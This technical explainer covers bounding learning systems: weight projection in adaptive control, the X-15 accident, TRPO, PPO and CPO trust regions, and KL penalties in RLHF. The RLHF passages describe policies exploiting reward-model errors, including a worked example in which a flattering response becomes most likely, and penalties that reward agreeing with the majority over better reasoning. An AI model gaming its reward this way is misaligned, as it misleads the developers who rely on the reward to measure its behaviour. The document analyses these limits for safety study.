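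The operator starts with the rate of change that the learning rule proposes. If θ is between −15 and 15, the weight moves at that rate. If θ lies beyond 15 in either direction but the proposed change would bring it back, the rate also stands. Otherwise the operator multiplies the rate by

(θmax² − θ²) / (θmax² − θ′max²)

This factor is 1 at the inner limit. It falls to about 0.42 when θ is −16, to 0.12 at −16.5 and to zero at −16.7.

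The weight cannot cross the outer limit, because the product there is zero however fast the learning rule would otherwise move the weight outwards. This argument uses no fact about the plant, so Hussain and colleagues state the bound on θ as independent of the system's dynamics. Even if the plant were unstable, θ would stay between −16.7 and 16.7.

Because a computer updates the weight in steps, the weight can pass its limit under the smooth version. At −16.6 the factor is about 0.06, so a proposed step of −5 shrinks to −0.31 and still moves the weight to −16.91. An ordinary clip after each step keeps the weight within the limit.

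Projection also preserves the Lyapunov proof if θ* lies inside the inner limit. When θ is beyond that limit and moving outwards, it is moving away from θ*, so slowing it can only reduce V. The need to contain θ* sets a minimum size for the admissible set. For a plant with an action coefficient of 1, Hussain and colleagues require the inner limit to exceed the largest possible size of a plus the decay rate of the reference model. In the plant above, if a could range from −2 to 2, the inner limit would have to exceed 2 + 3 = 5. The maximum size depends on the lags that the engineer left out.

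### A limit of 16.7 and a limit of 20

The standard test case comes from Rohrs and colleagues. Engineers write its plant as 2/(s + 1), which means x changes at the rate −x + 2u. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the ideal weight is −1. According to these equations, any weight below −1 is also stable.

The full system also has a fast lag between the controller's command and the action that reaches the plant:

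229 / (s² + 30s + 229)

The lag settles in a fraction of a second, so it seems reasonable to ignore it. Hussain and colleagues work out what happens when the weight sits at the negative limit, −θmax. The behaviour of the closed loop then depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458·θmax

The system is stable if every root has a negative real part. For a cubic with positive coefficients and a leading coefficient of 1, this holds exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here the product is 31 × 259 = 8,029, so 229 + 458·θmax must be below 8,029, and θmax must be below about 17.03.

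A limit of 16.7 is just small enough to keep the system stable with the weight fixed at −16.7, where an oscillation takes about eleven seconds to fall by half. A limit of 20 would bound the weight just as reliably, but with the weight fixed at −20, oscillations double about every 1.3 seconds. The learning rule wouldn't restore stability, because large errors push θ towards its negative limit and would hold it there while the oscillation grew.

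In the main simulation, the command was a small constant plus a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, and the weight began at −0.65, near its ideal value. At that frequency, the lag and the plant together invert the signal, so the learner receives misleading evidence about which way to move the weight. Without projection, the output, the error and the weight all became unstable. With projection, every signal remained bounded. The weight drifted for 1,377.5 seconds, too long for a twenty-minute test to capture, before reaching the region near its limit, where it stayed.

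The same controller behaved very differently under other commands. With a slower sine wave, at 8 radians per second, the error stayed below 1 and projection never activated. A one-second pulse drove the weight into the boundary region within 0.9 seconds, and the weight left briefly before returning and staying there. Hussain and colleagues also swept the frequency from 16.1 down to 2 radians per second from six starting points. Three runs ended at the boundary, one reached it several times before settling inside, and two never reached it.

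A constant command of 10, which should be about the easiest to follow, produced a limit cycle, an oscillation that repeats without growing or dying away. The weight entered the boundary region at 1.80 seconds, left at 9.82, re-entered at 9.84 and kept repeating this pattern. The signals were bounded, but the controller never reached a fixed setting.

### Why the signals stay bounded

Hussain and colleagues' theorem covers any bounded command and any starting weight within the limits. It requires the closed loop to be stable with the weight fixed at −θmax, for every value of a in the assumed range. The loop must also be stable in a thin layer next to that limit, and this layer must be thinner than the gap between the inner and outer limits. For the Rohrs plant, the layer is about 0.00000005 wide.

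The proof considers what happens when the error becomes large. Once e exceeds the largest value that x_m takes, x and e have the same sign, so the learning rule lowers θ. θ falls at a rate that grows with the square of the error, while the error grows at a rate at most roughly proportional to its size. If the error is large enough, the weight therefore reaches the layer before the error has grown much more. In the layer, the system behaves almost like the fixed, stable loop at −16.7, and its signals fall to a bounded level. The weight can move back out of the layer only when the error is no larger than the reference model's largest output. This sequence can repeat indefinitely without the signals growing without bound.

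Unlike the argument from four premises in the first section, this one works even though nearly half of the admissible set is unstable. If the weight is fixed at any value above 0.5, the feedback reinforces x, which grows without limit. At θ = 1, x would double in less than a second. Premise 2 therefore fails if the specification is that each permitted weight, left in place, must give a stable loop. The adaptive system remains bounded because its learning rule moves the weight away from such values. An engineer who switched learning off while θ was above 0.5 would lose that protection, even if θ was well within its limits.

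The guarantee is also too loose to define acceptable behaviour. With the constants that Hussain and colleagues give for this plant, their formula produces a bound on the signals in the hundreds of billions, for a command that never exceeds 2.15. The bound serves the theorem's purpose of ruling out unlimited growth, but a specification for an aircraft or a heater would have to be far tighter.

### Moving between stable settings

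A learning policy can be unstable even if every weight setting it is permitted to use would be stable when fixed. The two alternating policies in the first section are an example. As matrices acting on the pair (x, y), they are A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]], and alternating them multiplies the state by 4 every two steps.

That admissible set had only two members, which may seem contrived. A continuous range has the same problem. Replace each 2 with 1.9, and let a weight t between 0 and 1 blend the two policies:

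M(t) = [[0, 1.9(1 − t)], [1.9t, 0]]

With t fixed, two steps multiply the state by 3.61·t(1 − t), which is at most 0.9025, so every fixed t from 0 to 1 is stable. But a learner that switches between t = 0 and t = 1 can make the state grow by a factor of 3.61 every two steps. Projection onto the range would not prevent this, because t never leaves the range.

Limiting the size of each update helps here. If t may change by at most 0.05 per step, any two successive steps multiply each part of the state by at most 3.61 × 1.05²/4, or about 0.995, so the state shrinks whatever path t takes. This requires limits on both the range of t and its change per step, since slow drift can eventually leave any range and fast changes within a stable range can make the state grow.

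### Quiet periods and bursts

Weights often drift because a well-behaved system gives its learner little information. Suppose a controller has two weights and computes u = θ₁x + θ₂r, and a steady command holds both x and r at 1. Then only the sum of the weights affects the action. The pairs (2, 3) and (−95, 100) give identical results, so the learner cannot use the data to distinguish them, and a small disturbance can push the weights a long way along the line between them. When the command changes, the two pairs produce very different actions.

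Persistent excitation prevents this. It requires the inputs to vary enough, within every time window of some fixed length, to reveal an error in any combination of weights. Mathematically, the input vector times its own transpose, averaged over each window, must give a matrix whose eigenvalues all exceed a fixed positive number. For the constant inputs above, the matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has an eigenvalue of zero in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other.

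Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that engineers can often obtain persistent excitation by choosing the command signal, and that one family of robust designs relies on this instead of changing the learning rule. The machine then has to keep moving in order to learn. They recount that in 1960 Feldbaum described this conflict between probing a system to learn about it and being cautious enough to keep it stable. Variation also does not help at frequencies where the engineer's model is wrong. The sine wave in the Rohrs example varied constantly, and it drove the weight towards instability.

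A lack of excitation can also cause bursting, in which long calm periods alternate with sudden oscillations or surges. The leak from the table can produce it. Suppose an unstable plant's state x changes at the rate x − g·x, so the gain g must exceed 1 to stabilise it, and g changes at the rate x² − 0.01·g. Suppose g starts at 3 and x at 0.01. The controller quickly drives x towards zero, which removes the signal that would keep g high. The gain leaks below 1 after about 110 seconds, and x starts to grow. By then x is so small that it doesn't return to 0.01 until about 282 seconds, when the gain has fallen to 0.18.

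Within another ten seconds x surges to about 0.8, eighty times its starting size. The surge gives the learner a strong signal, which pushes the gain up to about 1.8. The system then settles, and the gain starts to leak away again. Later bursts in this example are smaller, and in a real machine background noise would shorten the quiet periods. Projection could prevent the bursts by keeping g above 1.5, but the engineer would have to know beforehand that the plant needs a gain above 1.

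### The X-15's adaptive gains

The best-known accident involving adaptive control was the loss of the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, on 15 November 1967. It killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. A 2014 NASA review by Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, calls it the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

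The X-15's MH-96 controller kept each gain between a fixed minimum and maximum. Within those limits, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised each gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, then tried to hold the oscillation below a set size. At high altitude, where the air was too thin for the control surfaces to have much effect, the gains rose to their maximum. As the aircraft descended, the surfaces became effective again, and a gain within the limits could then be too high for stability. Play in the mechanical linkage delayed the small oscillations that should have caused the controller to reduce the gain.

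Even so, the controller flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. But on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. One cause was that the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the stable value for the conditions, and the pitch axis was using all the available control movement. The gain limit was the same at every altitude, so a gain within it could still be dangerous.

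The fatal flight is less clear-cut. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr conclude that an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment triggered the accident. Adams also had a heavy workload, unreliable instruments and reassuring messages from the ground, and the aircraft entered a spin. It came out of the spin at 10:34:30. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and at 10:34:54 the aircraft began to break up. Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the loads from these oscillations, and list the controller's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor.

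They chart the gains as percentages of their maximum but don't mention any gain leaving its range, so the accident is poor evidence that a limit failed to hold. The two earlier incidents better support the narrower point that a permitted gain can be unstable.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, simulated the accident by reducing one control surface's effectiveness by 80%. The simulated MH-96 lost control, while a modern adaptive controller with a bound on its weights completed the flight. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the bound, because the new controller also used more measurements, accounted for the limits of the control surfaces and had a stronger fixed controller underneath. The 80% loss was also an assumption about what the electrical fault did. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, later used reconstructed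 flight data and reached new conclusions about why the controller performed poorly.

### Deep networks in the loop

Annaswamy and Fradkov date the growth of neural-network controllers to the 1990s. More recent designs adjust every layer of a deep network while the machine runs, and their Lyapunov proofs extend the one at the start of this section. Suppose that x changes at the rate f(x) + u + d, where f is an unknown function. The controller uses a network Φ(x, θ) to estimate f and cancel it, and adds ordinary feedback:

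u = desired rate of change − Φ(x, θ) − k·e

The weights change at the rate γ·Jᵀe, with projection, where e is the distance from the desired path and J contains the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights.

In the earlier proof, the unknown terms cancelled because the action was linear in θ. A deep network's output is nonlinear in its weights, so only the terms linear in θ − θ* cancel. Three terms remain: the nonlinear remainder, the error the network would make even with its ideal weights, and the disturbance d. If their magnitudes sum to at most c, the rate of change of V is at most −k·e² + c·|e|.

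Projection is what makes c finite. If all the weights must stay within a distance R of zero, and θ* does too, they can never be more than 2R apart, so the curvature term has a maximum on any bounded range of x. The same fact limits the weight part of V. From there, a few lines of algebra show that the error eventually satisfies

e² ≤ 4R²/γ + (c/k)²

up to an amount that shrinks towards zero. With R = 10, γ = 1,000, c = 2 and k = 10, the error ends up no larger than about 0.66.

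The proof also depends heavily on its other assumptions. The equation for x must be correct, with no lag between u and its effect. The disturbance must have a known maximum, and the network must be able to approximate f closely with some weights inside the set. The approximation only has to hold on a bounded range of x, so the proof must also show that x never leaves that range. If the range extends one unit on either side of the desired path and the error starts at 0.5, then with the numbers above the error can never exceed about 0.81, so x stays within the range and the proof holds.

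Doubling R to 20 pushes the bound on the error outside the range where the approximation holds. The curvature term grows roughly with the square of the distance between weights, so if it made up 1.5 of the original c, it now makes up 6. That raises c to 6.5 and the bound to about 1.42. In theory, a larger γ or k would bring the bound back within range. But faster learning and stronger feedback are risky in a plant with an unmodelled lag, as the Rohrs example showed for feedback. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) therefore advise in their textbook *Adaptive Control* making the underlying controller robust before adding adaptation to it.

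Choosing R is harder than choosing the limit for a single gain. In the scalar plant, the engineer could calculate a minimum from the range of a and the reference model, but no comparable formula gives the size of a network's ideal weights. Rescaling makes the choice somewhat easier, because many weight settings compute the same function and only one has to lie inside the set. An engineer can train the network on recorded data beforehand and set R somewhat above the size of the trained weights, but the plant may later change so that the best weights lie outside the set. A larger R covers more such changes but weakens the guarantee on the error.

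Calculating R also doesn't involve testing the individual policies inside the set. The proof treats the network's mistakes as a bounded disturbance and relies on the feedback term, k·e, to contain them. Showing that each permitted weight setting is acceptable on its own requires either a certificate for the whole set or a network whose structure makes every setting stable.

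## Trust regions and the size of each policy update

Adaptive control mostly limits the values a controller's weights can take, while reinforcement learning more often limits how much each update can change the policy's outputs. It limits the change because the data for each update were collected with the old policy, and the updated policy may encounter situations those data don't cover.

### How a one per cent change moves a robot

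Suppose a robot walks along a ledge and cannot climb back if it steps off. Under the old policy it never steps off, but under the new one it does so with probability 0.01 at each step. The total variation distance between the two policies is only 0.01 at every point on the ledge, yet the chance that the robot is still on the ledge after 100 steps drops from 1 to 0.37.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99 these multipliers add up to 100. With the same weighting applied to time, the new policy spends half its time on the ground, where the old policy has no data because it never went there. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves that the total variation distance between any two policies' discounted state visits is at most γ/(1 − γ) times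 the average distance between their actions. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 99, so a one per cent change in actions could change up to 99 per cent of the states visited.

Most methods choose an update with an estimate that ignores this shift. They compute each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the old policy's average in that state, assuming the old policy makes every later choice. The estimate, called the surrogate objective, is the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visited.

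The surrogate can be badly wrong. Suppose a robot passes two valves. Opening a valve earns 1 point, but opening both causes a flood that costs 1,000 points. The old policy opens neither, and the new one opens each independently with probability 0.1. Opening either valve seems worth 1 point, because the old policy would leave the other closed. The surrogate therefore predicts a gain of 0.2 points. The true change is 0.2 − 0.01 × 1,000, a loss of 9.8 points.

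The proof in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO) uses the same observation. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first departure from the old policy but leaves out the effect of a second, so its error grows with the square of the probability of departing. The error also grows with the number of pairs of steps at which two departures could happen, which is 4,950 for 100 steps.

### TRPO's improvement bound

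TRPO's theorem subtracts a penalty large enough to cover this error:

change in return ≥ surrogate gain − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² × maximum KL

The return is the expected discounted total reward. ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and the maximum KL is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. Maximising the right-hand side can never lower the return, because the right-hand side is zero when the policy is unchanged.

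At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 39,600ε, so a maximum KL of 0.01 nats gives a penalty of 396ε. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, the theorem allows a loss of 396 points, even though no return can exceed 100.

A smaller ε shrinks the possible gain as well, so it doesn't help. A KL of 0.01 keeps total variation below about 0.071 in each state, which limits the surrogate gain to about 14ε. The theorem can't guarantee an improvement at this step size, because that would require a maximum KL below about 0.000013 nats.

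According to the TRPO paper, the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small, so the practical algorithm replaces it with a hard limit on KL, set to 0.01 in the paper's robot experiments. The algorithm also limits the average KL instead of the maximum, and it ignores errors in the estimated advantages. The paper could compare the average and maximum limits only on a small problem, balancing a pole on a cart. The version that limited the maximum learned somewhat more slowly. The paper concludes that the two limits have similar effects, but one easy task is weak evidence for that.

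### The natural gradient step

TRPO still has to find the best step within its limit. Ordinary gradient ascent follows the direction that improves the objective fastest per unit of weight change. The natural gradient follows the direction that improves it fastest per unit of KL divergence, using the Fisher matrix F to convert one into the other. If g lists the slopes of the surrogate with respect to each weight, the problem is to

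maximise g·Δ subject to ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ

and the solution is

Δ = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g

Suppose a policy has two weights, each with a slope of 1, and F has 10,000 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so behaviour is far more sensitive to the first weight. With a limit of δ = 0.01, an ordinary gradient step raises both weights by 0.0014 and gains 0.0028. The natural step raises the first weight by 0.000014 and the second by 0.14, and gains 0.14, which is fifty times as much for the same estimated change in behaviour.

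The natural gradient is older than TRPO, but earlier versions multiplied F⁻¹g by a fixed number, so if the gradient tripled, the KL of the step grew ninefold. TRPO recalculates the step length at every update, then runs a line search that shortens the step if the approximations behind it are too optimistic. In the paper's simulations, TRPO solved all four tasks, while the older method did well on the two easier ones but never got the hopping or walking robot to move forward.

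### PPO's clipping rule

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar reliability without the Fisher matrix. With r for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A for the action's advantage, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) maximises the average over sampled actions of

min(r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearer end. Suppose the old policy chose a good action with probability 0.5. The objective rises until the new probability reaches 0.6 and is flat after that. For a bad action it is flat below 0.4. If a good action has become less likely by mistake, the objective keeps its slope, so training can still correct the error.

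On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82 and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. Training with neither averaged −0.39 because the policy scored far below random on one task.

A flat objective removes the incentive to go further, but it doesn't stop the policy from moving. *EPIC* (2026) illustrates this with an old policy that chooses between a good action and a bad one with equal probability. When the bad action's probability falls to 0.4, both ratios reach their limits, and the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. At a probability of 0.01, the clipped objective has the same value, but the divergence is 1.6 nats, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

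A policy can get that far because its weights affect many states at once, so a sample from one state can change the probabilities in another. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that clipped samples then provide no gradient to bring the policy back. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) adds that the first step of every update is unclipped because all the ratios start at 1. If that step is large enough, it can move the ratios outside the band.

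### How far PPO moved in experiments

The early tests used small networks and simulated robots. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) concluded that clipping restrains the ratios without strictly bounding them. Engstrom and colleagues then measured both the ratios and the divergence while training a simulated humanoid. PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit, but its average KL stayed small by TRPO's standard. Both results also held on states not used in training.

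They also ran PPO with clipping but without the usual extras, such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. Its average KL tended to rise during training, while standard PPO's peaked halfway through and then fell. Both versions used the same clipping, so how far PPO moves the policy evidently depends a good deal on its other settings.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the surrogate with the true reward. The two matched fairly well early in training, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. Using much more data largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO. Gradients estimated from the usual 2,000 or so samples also correlated poorly with the true gradient, so the estimation error that TRPO's theorem leaves out was large in practice.

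Newer work has not restored the missing guarantee. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that clipping defines no formal trust region, although a separate theory gives the clipped objective its own improvement guarantee. According to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), many implementations now also measure the KL divergence and end the update early if it exceeds a limit. This check detects drift on the sampled states, but only after the step that caused it.

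### CPO and limits on expected cost

A limit on step size applies equally to updates that make a policy more dangerous and updates that make it safer. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds a cost separate from the reward, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and requires the expected discounted total cost to stay at or below a limit d. Each update maximises the surrogate reward while keeping the average KL at or below δ and the current policy's measured cost plus the predicted change at or below d. If an earlier error has left the policy over the cost limit and no step within the KL limit can fix that, CPO uses one update only to reduce the cost, regardless of the reward.

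The predicted change in cost uses the old policy's state visits, so it can be wrong in the same way as the surrogate reward. Achiam and colleagues bound the damage:

expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1 − γ)²

ε_C is the largest change in expected cost, up or down, that can result from any state by taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the policy could exceed its limit by about 1,400ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, the total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε_C is below about 0.07. CPO's experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the possible excess to about 5,600ε_C and the maximum total to 200.

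The CPO bound is closer to practice than TRPO's theorem in one respect, because it needs only the average KL over states that the old policy visits. TRPO's theorem needs the maximum over all states, which nobody can measure in a large problem. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* had used a similar average to bound TRPO's worst case. Using the average introduces a square root into the CPO bound, so cutting δ a hundredfold reduces the possible excess only tenfold. The bound also still depends on ε_C, which is a maximum over all states, including those for which there are no data.

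*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the result to a stricter kind of cost constraint. Like CPO's, its bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks, and leaves out the error from estimating costs with samples.

In simulation, CPO did far better than its worst case. Achiam and colleagues trained a point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, and the first two also to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The constraint applies to average cost, and CPO kept that average close to the limit throughout, while a method that learned the size of a penalty repeatedly overshot or undershot. Fixed penalties were even harder to set. For the four-legged robot in the circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to huge average costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

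### Trust regions for language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each token is an action. Training normally rewards the finished response without discounting, so γ is 1 and TRPO's penalty divides by zero. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive two replacements for responses of up to T tokens, where ξ is the largest possible size of the reward:

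penalty A = 2ξT(T − 1) × (maximum total variation at any token)²

penalty B = 4ξ × (expected sum of the total variation over the response)

The true gain is at least the surrogate gain minus either penalty. Suppose every response has 1,000 tokens, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and total variation is 0.01 at each token. Penalty A is then about 200 and penalty B is 40, so neither bound is informative, because the expected reward cannot fall by more than 1. If total variation is 0.0001 at each token, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.4, and both bounds are informative. Penalty B is better when a few tokens change a lot and the rest hardly change, because a single large change makes penalty A useless.

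Practical methods still replace the worst case with an average. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from a bound on the largest whole-response divergence for any prompt, then constrains the average over a batch. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) derives a KL limit from clipping. If every token's ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the divergence over a response is at most 0.223 nats times the average response length, or 223 nats for 1,000 tokens. The limit is much tighter for small updates, but it holds only if the ratios stay in range, which clipping doesn't ensure.

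Qi and colleagues object to using the probability ratio to measure how far a policy has moved. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it, even though less than a thousandth of the total probability has moved. If a token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip it, although 19 per cent of the probability has moved to other tokens. Their method, DPPO, blocks an update when the estimated divergence is too large and the update would increase it further. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. This never exceeds total variation but can underestimate it. For example, if only two other tokens swap probabilities, the estimate is zero.

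They tested whether a trust region is needed by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve. Methods without a trust region eventually collapsed despite very low learning rates, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores. To find the cause, they took an unstable method and blocked only the updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded response by 0.5 or more. These made up no more than 0.5 per cent of updates, but blocking them kept training stable. Blocking only drops of 0.8 or more did not. A batch average can hide changes this rare, so the result supports the theory's emphasis on extremes.

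DPPO's stability also depended on which old policy it measured distance from. Language-model training typically uses one program to generate responses and another to calculate updates, and the two can produce different probabilities even with identical weights. DPPO was stable when it measured distance from the generating program's probabilities. When Qi and colleagues instead used probabilities recalculated by the training program, the mismatch between the programs grew and performance collapsed. Checking the weights against a limit, even a perfectly enforced one, would not have revealed this difference in behaviour.

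In larger tests, on models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than clipping. Those tests compare rewards and scores on mathematics problems, so they don't show how far the policy moved on prompts outside the training set.

*TROLL* (2025) limits each update by projecting the new policy's probabilities for each token onto nearby ones within a fixed KL divergence of the old policy's. This is a hard limit on the projected probabilities, but the projection runs only during training. The trained model uses its unprojected probabilities, and only an extra penalty during training keeps these close to the projected ones.

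### Many small steps

All these step limits restart at each update. A KL limit of 0.01 allows a total variation distance of up to about 0.07 per update. By the triangle inequality, the policy's distance from its starting point is at most the sum of the steps. After 15 updates that sum can reach 1.06, but total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound no longer restricts the policy. TRPO's runs on Atari games took 500 updates.

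Actual drift can be nearly as large as this sum. Suppose a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with variance 1. The KL divergence between two such policies is half the squared difference between their means, so a limit of 0.01 lets the mean move by up to 0.14 per update. Fifteen updates of that size in the same direction move the mean by 2.1. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then 2.25 nats, and the total variation distance is 0.71. The divergence grows with the square of the number of updates and reaches 100 nats after 100 updates.

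Smaller steps could in principle keep the total change within bounds. To guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.1 after 500 updates, each update could add at most 0.0002. By Pinsker's inequality, that means a KL limit of 0.00000008 nats per update, which is far too small for useful learning.

TRPO's improvement guarantee carries over from one update to the next, so if each update provably raises the return, 500 updates do too. But the return reflects only what the reward measures, so a policy can improve at every update and still end up far from any tested behaviour.

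CPO's cost limit doesn't weaken over successive updates in the same way. At each update, CPO measures the current policy's cost again and compares it with the same limit d, so the formula for the worst-case excess over d is the same at every update. Limiting the total change in behaviour likewise requires a fixed point of comparison, such as a single reference policy from which distance is measured.

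## KL penalties in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT, measures distance from one fixed reference policy, usually the language model as it stood just before reinforcement learning began. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong, and a policy trained to raise those scores can exploit the errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the main purpose of the KL penalty as limiting this exploitation by keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

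### The objective and its optimum

Training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β is the price of each nat of divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2019.

The best policy has a simple formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the new policy's probability of response y, π_ref(y) the reference policy's, and r(y) the reward. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a multiplier ν for that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

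r(y) − β · (ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + ν = 0

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that doesn't depend on y into a constant Z, gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time, a detailed one 9% and a flattering one 1%, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 74%, 20% and 6%. With β = 0.25, they are 3%, 14% and 84%. Multiplying every reward by four has the same effect as dividing β by four, so a value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

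*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy given by the formula does too. But language models ordinarily give every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so in practice the protection against a response depends on how small its probability is under the reference policy.

### One budget for the whole response

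A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio for the whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over responses that the new policy writes gives

KL(whole response) = expected sum of the KL at each token

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The policy can also reach about the same total by raising one token's probability from 0.000045 to nearly 1 and following the reference policy for the rest of the response.

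*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a similar problem in training without known answers, where the reward depends on whether a response's final answer agrees with the majority. Changing the few tokens of the answer increases the KL divergence less than changing the long reasoning before it, so the penalty favours policies that converge on an answer without reasoning any better.

Implementations differ in where they put the penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt, adds it to the loss instead.

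GRPO also estimates the divergence from sampled tokens alone, using s − ln s − 1, where s is the token's reference probability divided by its new probability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the gradient of this estimate can be too large, which can destabilise training. Suppose a token's probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, so that s = 100. The gradient then pushes the probability back up with a weight of s − 1 = 99, when the correct weight for a token sampled from the current policy is ln s, or about 4.6. DeepSeek fixed this by multiplying the estimate by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

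### What a KL limit guarantees about one event

A developer may care about one particular event, such as the model giving out a dangerous recipe. Call its probability p under the reference policy and q under the new one. Sorting all responses into two groups, those with the event and those without, cannot increase the KL divergence. The KL divergence over whole responses is therefore at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

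For a given KL limit, the worst case is the largest q that satisfies this. A policy can reach it by raising the probability of every response in the first group by one factor and lowering the probability of the others by another. The table shows the worst case for an event with a reference probability of one in a million. The last column is for a different limit, under which each response can be at most e^K times as likely as under the reference policy, where K is the number in the first column.

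| K | Largest probability with KL of at most K nats | Largest probability with every ratio at most e^K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

The columns differ so much because KL divergence is an average of log ratios. In the bottom row, the KL limit lets the event become about 760,000 times as likely, a log ratio of 13.5. The new policy produces the event only 76% of the time, and the other responses have a log ratio of about −1.4, which brings the average down to 10. With a limit of 13.8 nats, the event can become certain. A cap on every ratio applies to each response separately, so low ratios on some responses can't offset a high ratio on another. The cap implies the corresponding KL limit, but not the reverse.

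These are worst cases. Training won't push a policy to use its whole KL budget on making a bad event more likely unless the reward favours that event. The table shows how much protection remains if that happens.

### Limits on the probability ratio

Best-of-n sampling imposes a ratio limit without training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. A response can be returned only if it is among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times its reference probability. With n = 16, a response with a one-in-a-million reference probability is returned at most 16 times in a million on average, even if the reward model scores it highest.

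Quantilization, which Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the reference policy's responses by reward and samples from a top fraction of them. If that fraction is 1%, no response becomes more than 100 times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 100 times the reference policy's, however wrong the reward is. Among policies that obey the same ratio limit, this one has the highest expected reward.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective also satisfies a ratio limit: no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.1 the limit is e^10, so the probability of the one-in-a-million event is at most about 2.2%, compared with the 76% that a 10-nat limit would allow. With β = 0.04 the limit is a factor of 72 billion, which is too large to constrain that event at all. The ratio limit is guaranteed only at the exact optimum, which training may not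 reach.

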